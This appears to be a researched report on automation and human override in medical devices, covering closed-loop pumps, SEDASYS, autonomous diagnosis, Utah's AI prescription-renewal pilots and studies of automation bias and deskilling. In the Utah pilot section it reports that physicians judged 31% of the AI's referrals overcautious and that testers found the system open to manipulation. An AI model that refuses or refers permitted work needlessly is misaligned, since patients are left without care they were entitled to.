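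If a device's instructions tell the user to recognise an emerging danger and step in, the FDA asks the manufacturer for test results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk. The agency also suggests letting trainees experience failures in practice sessions, since people who supervise automation tend to lose attention and skill.

### Insulin pumps

People usually have more time to respond when an insulin pump has a problem. If delivery stops, glucose typically takes hours to reach a dangerous level, whereas the sedated patient had five minutes. When the software loses the sensor signal, it can fall back to a preset background rate, and the wearer can switch to manual control when she wakes up or notices the alert. The FDA's binding rule for insulin-dosing software covers such losses of signal.

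Too much insulin is the more urgent danger. An ordinary pump can only lower glucose, so if a faulty sensor reads too high, the pump may add insulin that nobody can remove. Switching to a fallback mode afterwards does not help much, so limits on the automatic dose matter more. For example, if a false reading led Control-IQ to calculate a 3-unit correction, it would automatically deliver only 60% of that, or 1.8 units, and the error would do less harm.

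Hospitals can use devices that both raise and lower blood sugar. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* (Leelarathna, English and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that randomly assigned 24 critically ill adults to automated control or the hospital's usual insulin protocol. The algorithm controlled both insulin and an infusion of sugar solution, without input from nurses. It could therefore counteract its own insulin overdose, whereas someone wearing a device at home has to be awake enough to eat to correct one.

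The trials of Diabeloop's DBLG2 offer some evidence that a device can stay safe when its user does nothing. When people stopped announcing daytime meals, their glucose control got somewhat worse but no more dangerous on average. But a missed meal announcement is a much milder problem than a broken sensor.

### SEDASYS and the anaesthetist nearby

SEDASYS, a sedation machine from a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, shows how a regulator weighed built-in safeguards against human rescue. It gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative that can stop a patient's breathing, to adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. Without the machine, an anaesthesia professional usually gave propofol, or a nurse gave other sedatives under the doctor's direction.

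FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) lists the machine's limits. The doctor's team chose the dose rate, but the initial maintenance rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or about 5 mg a minute for a person of 70 kg. After each increase, the machine blocked further increases for three minutes to give the drug time to act. To check how sedated the patient was, it prompted her with a sound or a vibration to squeeze a handset, and it limited increases according to her responses. It gave no propofol unless oxygen was available.

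The machine responded in stages as a patient's blood oxygen fell. Below 96% it raised the flow of oxygen. At 92% it sounded a "yellow" alarm and suspended the propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the reading recovered. If the patient stopped breathing or blood oxygen fell too low, the machine sounded a "red" alarm and stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it by hand. A factory machine likewise needs a deliberate reset after an emergency stop.

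Under the definition that IEC adopted in 2020, a device that interrupts and restarts a sedative infusion in response to oxygen readings is a closed-loop device. A device that only stops the infusion when oxygen drops below a threshold is not, because it is not designed to control the oxygen level. The yellow alarm therefore seems to fall inside the definition and the red alarm outside it. This matters because a device that restarts by itself can resume the sedative after a normal reading even if the patient has not recovered.

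The designers made the safeguards strict where the right response was clear and deliberately left less certain decisions to the doctor. Low blood pressure set off a red alarm but did not change the dose, because the patient might be having a vasovagal reaction, the reflex behind ordinary fainting, and cutting the sedative might then be the wrong response. Clinicians could also give a small extra dose during an alarm, although the machine warned them first.

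The FDA hesitated for years over whether this was enough. In May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions, according to The Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* reports that the panel wanted the labelling to require a team of three during use. The agency's device centre still rejected the application, and the company appealed. The FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013, three years after Europe and Canada did, and only for patients in reasonably good health.

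The approval still relied on a person nearby. According to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System*, the company committed to offering the machine only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Whoever gave the sedation needed training in managing propofol's effects on the heart and breathing. The FDA also ordered post-approval studies. According to Innolitics' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*, these would track how users responded to alarms and when anaesthesia professionals had to rescue a patient, so that the agency could judge whether to drop the requirement to have one available. Requiring human backup at first and counting how often it is needed is a sensible way to decide whether to keep it.

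*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* lists SEDASYS among innovations that failed, and gives safety, the quality of anaesthesia and money as possible reasons for such failures. The approval condition may have weakened the business case, since a clinic that must keep an anaesthesia professional nearby saves less by buying the machine. The failure of SEDASYS is therefore weak evidence about whether its safeguards worked.

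### Faults that nobody foresaw

Critics of this approach can point out that a device responds only to the faults its designers thought of. IEC partly acknowledges this in its standard, where it tells manufacturers to identify the disturbances that matter for their controller and notes that the values of these disturbances are usually unpredictable.

Even specialists leave out obvious risks. The FDA's 2021 draft guidance listed eight factors to consider about a sensor's performance, but omitted sensor failure and calibration drift, in which a sensor slowly becomes less accurate. The agency added the first at Medtronic's request and the second at GE's, according to Al-Faruque (2023), *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*. SEDASYS needed a similar correction after it went on sale. In February 2016 the FDA approved changes to how the device's software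 handled false signals from the pulse oximeter (beudamed, *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*).

People have an advantage over automatic controllers when a reading is false. A nurse who sees an oxygen reading drop to 60% while the patient sits up and chats will look for a loose sensor clip. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* notes that clinical staff may recognise and ignore false readings, but a controller that cannot recognise them will act on them.

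Defenders reply that manufacturers can test a device under far more conditions than they can list. The FDA recommends systematically combining disturbances and uncertainties to stress the finished device under the worst plausible conditions. Much of this testing uses simulated patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes how an engineer builds a mathematical model of the body, varies its parameters widely to create virtual patients, and runs the controller on each one. Researchers have evaluated insulin pumps this way. The engineer can also connect the real pump to a simulated patient, which may reveal hardware faults.

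Simulation can test combinations that would be unethical to try on people, such as a failed sensor during heavy bleeding. But the virtual patients vary only in the ways built into the model. The FDA therefore expects the model used for testing to differ from the one used to design the controller, so that the manufacturer isn't checking the controller against the same assumptions used to design it. The IEC standard acknowledges that capturing the full range of human variation may not be feasible, partly because of ethical limits on experiments.

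Clinical trials could fill some of the gap, but *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (Lenz, 2022) notes that they were not a major focus of the FDA's draft. The final version gives no specific recommendations for them. Trials also tend to miss rare faults because they include only a few hundred patients. If a dangerous combination arises once in 10,000 treatments, a trial of 300 patients has about a 3% chance of including it.

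The objection applies much more to fallback modes than to dose limits, because a fallback mode starts only if the device detects that something is wrong. A dose limit works without detecting the problem, whether it is a broken sensor, a software bug or an intruder on the network. As a related protection, Johner Institute recommends that components outside the control loop check whether its output is plausible and intervene if it is not.

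The limit is hard to set because patients differ so much in how they react to a drug. A maximum dose low enough to protect the frailest may leave others undertreated. A maximum also doesn't protect a patient who gets too little, for instance because a tube is blocked or the pump has failed. The device can sound an alarm, or switch to a spare pump if it has one, but otherwise only a person can restore the treatment.

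## The case for devices that act without a clinician

A closed-loop pump keeps a patient safe until somebody can take over. Other devices complete the whole task, from reading the patient's condition to acting on it, with no clinician involved. Supporters argue that if a device performs well and clinicians are scarce or slow, patients who must wait for a clinician's approval may get treatment too late or not at all.

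The clinician may also introduce errors. Suppose a device is right in 95 of 100 cases (the numbers are invented), and the clinician reviewing its results catches three of its five mistakes but wrongly overrules four of its correct results. Patients get 94 right answers instead of 95, and they get them later. Review helps only if the clinician corrects more errors than she adds, which becomes harder as the device improves.

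### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. The chance of survival drops by roughly 7% to 10% with every minute without resuscitation or a shock, so there is rarely time to find a doctor who can read the heart rhythm. With an automated external defibrillator, the kind found in airports and schools, a bystander sticks two pads on the patient's chest and the device determines whether the rhythm calls for a shock.

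With a semi-automatic defibrillator, the bystander presses a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automatic one gives a warning and then delivers it. The button lets the bystander withhold a shock while somebody is touching the patient, but not give one that the device has ruled out. This limit is sensible because the bystander has probably never seen a heart tracing.

An implantable defibrillator acts with even less human involvement. It sits under the skin, monitors the heart through a wire and can deliver a shock within seconds of detecting a dangerous rhythm, often when the wearer is unconscious. No one approves the shock beforehand or can undo it afterward.

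People can still stop an implanted defibrillator from delivering another shock. A clinician can switch off shocks with a programming device or hold a magnet over the implant. On most models, the magnet suspends shocks while it stays in place and does not affect pacing, though the response depends on the model and its settings. Suspending shocks helps when a damaged wire triggers them repeatedly, or when a surgeon's electrical instruments produce signals that the implant could wrongly detect as fibrillation. While shocks are off, the implant does not protect the patient from fibrillation, so someone must watch her heart rhythm with an external defibrillator at hand.

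Early implanted defibrillators often treated people who did not need treatment. In 2012, Moss and colleagues reported a trial of 1,500 patients that compared conventional settings with more cautious ones. The conventional settings treated heart rates from 170 beats a minute after a few seconds. Waiting longer, or treating only rates of 200 and above, cut first episodes of unnecessary treatment by more than three quarters. Patients with the higher threshold also died about half as often as those with conventional settings. Changing when the device acts made it safer without requiring anyone to approve its shocks.

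### A diagnosis without a reading doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Early treatment prevents much of this blindness, but the damage often causes no symptoms at first, and many people with diabetes miss regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member in an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software returns one of two results: see an eye specialist, or test again in 12 months.

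The manufacturer tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Existing staff operated it after a few hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre judged the same eyes from wider photographs and cross-sectional scans, so the software had to match experts who had better images. The comparison covered the 819 people with complete results.

| Software's result | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
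|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The software detected disease in 87.4% of the people who had it (173 of 198) and correctly cleared 89.5% of those who did not (556 of 621). Of the 581 people whose result was to return in a year, 25 had disease that needed attention, or about one in 23.

That error rate would be unacceptable in a defibrillator. It is easier to defend in a test for a disease that usually develops over years, given to patients who might otherwise not have been examined. A false alarm leads only to a visit to a specialist, who examines the eye before treating it. The FDA also excluded people for whom waiting a year could be dangerous, such as pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly.

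The FDA imposed special controls on this type of device in place of a doctor's reading. The manufacturer must supply clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use, test whether the intended operators can use the device correctly, and provide a training programme. The manufacturer must also analyse the software's hazards, state the software's limits in the labelling, and have a protocol that identifies which later changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

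The FDA used the shorter 510(k) route to clear later eye-screening products, Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, autonomous diagnosis has spread to other fields. Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark in 2022 for reporting chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal, while a radiologist reports all the others. Skin Analytics' DERM received a CE mark in 2025 for assessing suspicious skin lesions without a clinician's review.

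Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99%, while the radiologists' routine reports had picked up 72%. The gap may be partly because radiologists can leave out findings they consider unimportant. But the software achieved this by being very cautious. It would have cleared only 130 images on its own, relieving radiologists of less than a tenth of their work. Of those images, 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

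US developers of newer tools for chest X-rays still keep a radiologist involved. In 2026 the FDA gave two generative AI products that draft reports "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. According to Mondaq, a physician reviews the output of both products.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing the same approach on drug treatment. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a licensing agency not to enforce certain state rules against a company during a trial. In October 2025 the office signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days.

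The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the software renews a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient can ask for a physician's review at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

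Human review decreases in phases. Under the original agreement, a physician would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy, and from then on they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first phase, in which each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. After the first phase, a physician who disagrees with a renewal can stop the next refill, but the patient may already have taken some of the medication.

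Utah's main argument is that ordinary prescription renewals are less careful than people assume. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. It also cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The shortage of providers may get worse. An executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

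Supporters also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. That share includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom a quicker renewal would not help much, so the number of deaths the software could prevent must be far smaller than 125,000.

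The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the system was live, called for its immediate suspension. It argues that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection to the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase.

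The state concedes part of the board's case in its memorandum. A pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least see and talk to the patient, while the software has only the patient's typed answers and a dispensing record. Missing laboratory results and clinic notes matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, without making either a condition of renewal.

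### What the first five months showed

The AI in Utah's prescribing pilot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9%. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

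For every 1,000 requests, this means 720 recommended renewals. The first reviewer disagreed with about 65 of them, and a second physician then reviewed those. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two reviewers accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, which leaves about 22 that neither accepted. But the second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the cases where the first physician had disagreed.

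The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer might approve the renewal without knowing about it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. These results show that the software usually reaches the same conclusion as a doctor given the same facts, but not that it collects the right facts or that patients are healthier.

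About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so physicians were still approving every renewal. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and the state could choose to extend it.

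Utah has also approved a second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce justified it by citing shortages that leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots from October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health will score photographs of patients' faces and then issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams.

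Nolla's conditions are clearer than Doctronic's. Two physicians review every prescription at first. To advance, the AI must agree with them at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a case it must refer to a physician. Doctronic's original contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. Doctronic's 91% rate of agreement with the first reviewer would not meet Nolla's standard.

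### Federal law and the value of a reviewer

Utah can set aside its own rules but not federal ones. Federal law requires prescription drugs to be prescribed by a practitioner licensed by law to do so. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the state has authorised it by statute to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November 2026 Holland & Knight still listed the prescription requirement among the federal limits on Utah's pilots.

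Utah handles the requirement by putting a licensed physician's name on every refill, even when that physician has only set the protocol the AI follows. The FDA told Politico that the pilot fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

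Whether such software is a medical device can depend on the clinician's role. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on them. As Mondaq notes, the FDA's January 2026 guidance keeps the independent-review requirement. It also relaxes the agency's approach to software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

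A program that recommends a blood-pressure drug can fall outside device regulation if it shows the doctor the patient's readings, the guideline it applied and the reasons for its choice. If it displays only the drug's name, it is probably a device, because the doctor has nothing to check. A version that advises the patient directly does not qualify for the exemption, because no professional is there to review the advice. IDx-DR would be a device in any case because it analyses images.

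The test makes sense if doctors use the explanation. But it covers only whether the software lets them review the reasons, and a busy doctor may accept the recommendation without reading them. A manufacturer could still sell the program without any FDA review of its accuracy, while the maker of IDx-DR had to run a 900-patient trial because no doctor would read the result. This is a strong point for supporters of autonomous devices, because it shows that removing the clinician can force a manufacturer to produce better evidence.

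### Rare cases, drift and errors that patients cannot see

Pilots, like trials of closed-loop devices, can miss rare dangers. For example, a review of 250 prescriptions has only a 22% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals. An autonomous device may also miss problems it was not designed to detect. An eye specialist checking for diabetic damage might notice a tumour, but IDx-DR detects only diabetic retinopathy.

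Supporters reply that the device should be limited to cases where surprises are unlikely or do little harm. Nolla's AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin's surface, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs shows how hard it is to draw such limits. The state's memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet proposes requiring laboratory results for three blood thinners and a diuretic on the list. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the state has since done so.

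Performance can also drift after release as patients, data or the software change, a risk the FDA raises in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", where a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious referrals. This could help patients, but the 91% agreement rate would then describe an older version of the system.

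Checking a sample of cases is a reasonable defence against drift, but it gives the individual patient little protection. Suppose a software update causes 20 wrong renewals in a month. If physicians check a random 10% of renewals, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one wrong one (1 − 0.9²⁰). At 5%, the low end of Doctronic's range, the chance falls to 64%. Each affected patient still has at least a 90% chance that no physician checks her renewal, and any check may come weeks after she began taking the pills.

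The patient is unlikely to notice a problem herself. A person with early eye disease sees normally, and someone on a blood thinner may not know that a newly added painkiller makes bleeding more likely. Her right to ask for a human physician helps only if she suspects something is wrong. The pharmacist is a better safeguard because he knows the drugs, but he does not see her laboratory results.

For patients in this position, the state relies on stopping the whole system. In the pilots that diagnose and treat, such as Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous operation, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The pause protects later patients even if none of them notices an error, but only if someone connects the first patient's injury to the prescription.

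## Whether people can take over correctly and in time

Utah's plan to hand every case back to physicians after a serious injury assumes that the physicians will catch the software's mistakes. All four positions on override depend on a similar assumption. A stop button helps only if a worker sees the danger, a surgeon's approval helps only if the surgeon spots a bad plan, and a pump with a failed sensor is safe only if a nurse responds before the patient is harmed.

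A person who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, work out what should happen instead, and do it soon enough. She may also need skills that she rarely practises because the machine usually does the work. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people notice errors and judge them correctly, mostly by giving doctors wrong advice from an AI system. They have studied the physical takeover far less, so there is the least evidence about the pumps and robots that leave people the least time to act.

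### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to check their output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Half were randomly given the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

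The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap mixes two effects. On three cases, the physicians given flawed advice lacked the help that the others received. Some may also have dropped a correct diagnosis they would have reached alone, and only this second effect is automation bias in the strict sense.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates overreliance on AI from mistakes that doctors would have made without it. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and saw the AI's suggestions in a randomly chosen subset. The software also generated suggestions in the other consultations, but the doctors could not see them. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor had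 seen it and 38.8% of the time if not. Much of the apparent deference was therefore doctors and software making the same mistake on hard cases. The 17-point difference may be overreliance, but with so few doctors it could be chance. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the software.

A larger trial in pathology shows the same overlap between AI and human errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared readings of the same material with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave its wrong answer in 93 of them. They had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those 93 readings, so only 12 changed from right to wrong.

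That is reassuring about automation bias, since the AI also helped to correct 477 wrong diagnoses, but it is less reassuring about override. A patient still has the wrong diagnosis even if her pathologist would have made the same mistake without the AI, and a reviewer who finds the same cases hard as the AI does is a poor safeguard in those cases.

A doctor who doubts an AI answer might check its sources, which some products now display. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported those answers, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 instances, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors who saw no support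 in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these instances, while those who thought at least one citation supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23. The study did not assign convincing citations at random, so doctors who were already wavering may have been readier to see support in them. Still, checking the sources, as a careful doctor would, protected doctors from the AI's errors mainly when the citations did not seem to support its answer.

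These effects are modest compared with an earlier result from radiology. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

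| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures do not apply directly to a clinic. No real AI was involved, and suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later images, compared with 2.3% of readings in the pathology trial. A radiologist might soon stop trusting software that was wrong 30% of the time, but she might trust it more than the volunteers did if it was wrong once a month.

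Experience seems to help in other studies too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments when the AI's estimate was sound and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy dropped among residents early in their training and held steady among advanced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Hospitals often leave the night shift to junior staff, who on this evidence are the most likely to be misled by a wrong output.

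Errors are harder to catch when the software misses a disease because, as with the stroke software, there is no alert to question. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Their eyes also rested on these images less often and more briefly, so the wrong advice seems to have made them search less thoroughly.

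Bad advice from people can also mislead doctors. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues gave participants human-written advice, labelled some of it as AI-generated, and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. Replacing the software with a second doctor would therefore not remove the problem. But a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient, while a software error can recur with every similar patient in every hospital that uses the product.

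### Whether unused skills fade

A doctor needs much the same skill to judge an AI's output as to do the task herself. If she loses that skill by using the AI, she becomes less able to take over with each year that the AI runs smoothly.

Such a loss can be looked for in colonoscopy because many clinics already record how well doctors perform. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on only some days. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The detection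 rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If AI exposure caused the whole drop, about six in every 100 patients left with an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

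Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. This matters because a doctor with nearly twice as many patients may simply have hurried.

The detection rate on days when the AI was on makes loss of skill a less obvious explanation. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. If they had only come to rely on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as before. The lower rates both with and without the AI suggest that the patients or the workload had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

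Later studies have not found a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Between the first and last periods, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after it was removed their rate was not significantly higher than before they had it.

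Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. They measured performance after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to override, because a doctor whose AI fails has to take over that same day. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also covers this situation, at a centre that installed AI in half of its rooms. Over three years, the detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline. The analysis could have missed a drop in the first weeks, but it should have detected a steady loss of skill.

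In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling". They prefer "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors who no longer need to search every frame may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with the software switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials. The evidence so far is a stronger reason to measure doctors' unaided performance than to be alarmed.

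### Reaching the patient in time

A team that has to free a patient from a robot may not have the extra minute that a doctor reading a scan can usually take. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* describes a drill in which the patient's heart stops during a robotic operation. Over three rounds of practice, the average time before teams began chest compressions fell from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. The times also became much more consistent, so practice seems to have helped the slowest teams most.

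Detaching the robot from the patient took 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with another system. The difference did not measurably delay compressions in the drill. It could matter more in an emergency where the surgeon must open the patient and work by hand.

These times are best read as a minimum for taking over from an autonomous robot, because the teams knew that an emergency was coming and nobody had to work out what a machine had just done or whether it was about to move again. A surgeon who took over halfway through an automated step would have to work out both before touching anything. There are few direct measurements of takeover from robots that choose their movements as they go, like SRT-H, partly because surgeons do not yet use such robots on patients.

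Closed-loop anaesthesia has a similar gap. Felippe and colleagues report slow responses from clinicians who already have control of the pump. Someone who first has to find out that the automation has ended will probably take longer to respond. Manufacturers of newer devices would need the kind of data on alarm responses that the FDA requested for SEDASYS.

MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports on device problems, contains some record of real emergencies. Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) analyzed 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In some cases broken or burnt pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient, and in about 9% an instrument had operated in a way nobody intended. In 1,104 cases the team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, postpone the procedure or continue without it. About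 7% of all reports involved a switch to another surgical technique, so surgeons have taken over from failing robots hundreds of times.

The database cannot show how often surgeons failed to take over in time. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions that they learn of, but individual surgeons report voluntarily, and many problems never reach the FDA. A report does not establish that the robot caused the harm, and the database does not count the operations that went well. If reports double in a year, the robots may have become less safe, surgeons may have used them twice as often, or a lawsuit may have prompted people to report old cases.

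The database could make takeovers look more dangerous than they are, because a takeover is more likely to be reported if the surgeon is too slow and someone is injured. If a robot freezes and she finishes by hand without anyone being hurt, there is little reason to report it. However, an injury that people blame on the surgeon may never be recorded as a device problem.

### When human review improves the result

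Reviewers do catch machine errors, sometimes most of them. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. On 86 occasions, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software. They were right on 76, including 52 where the software had missed a fracture. With a rare disease, software is likely to make errors that specialists can recognize.

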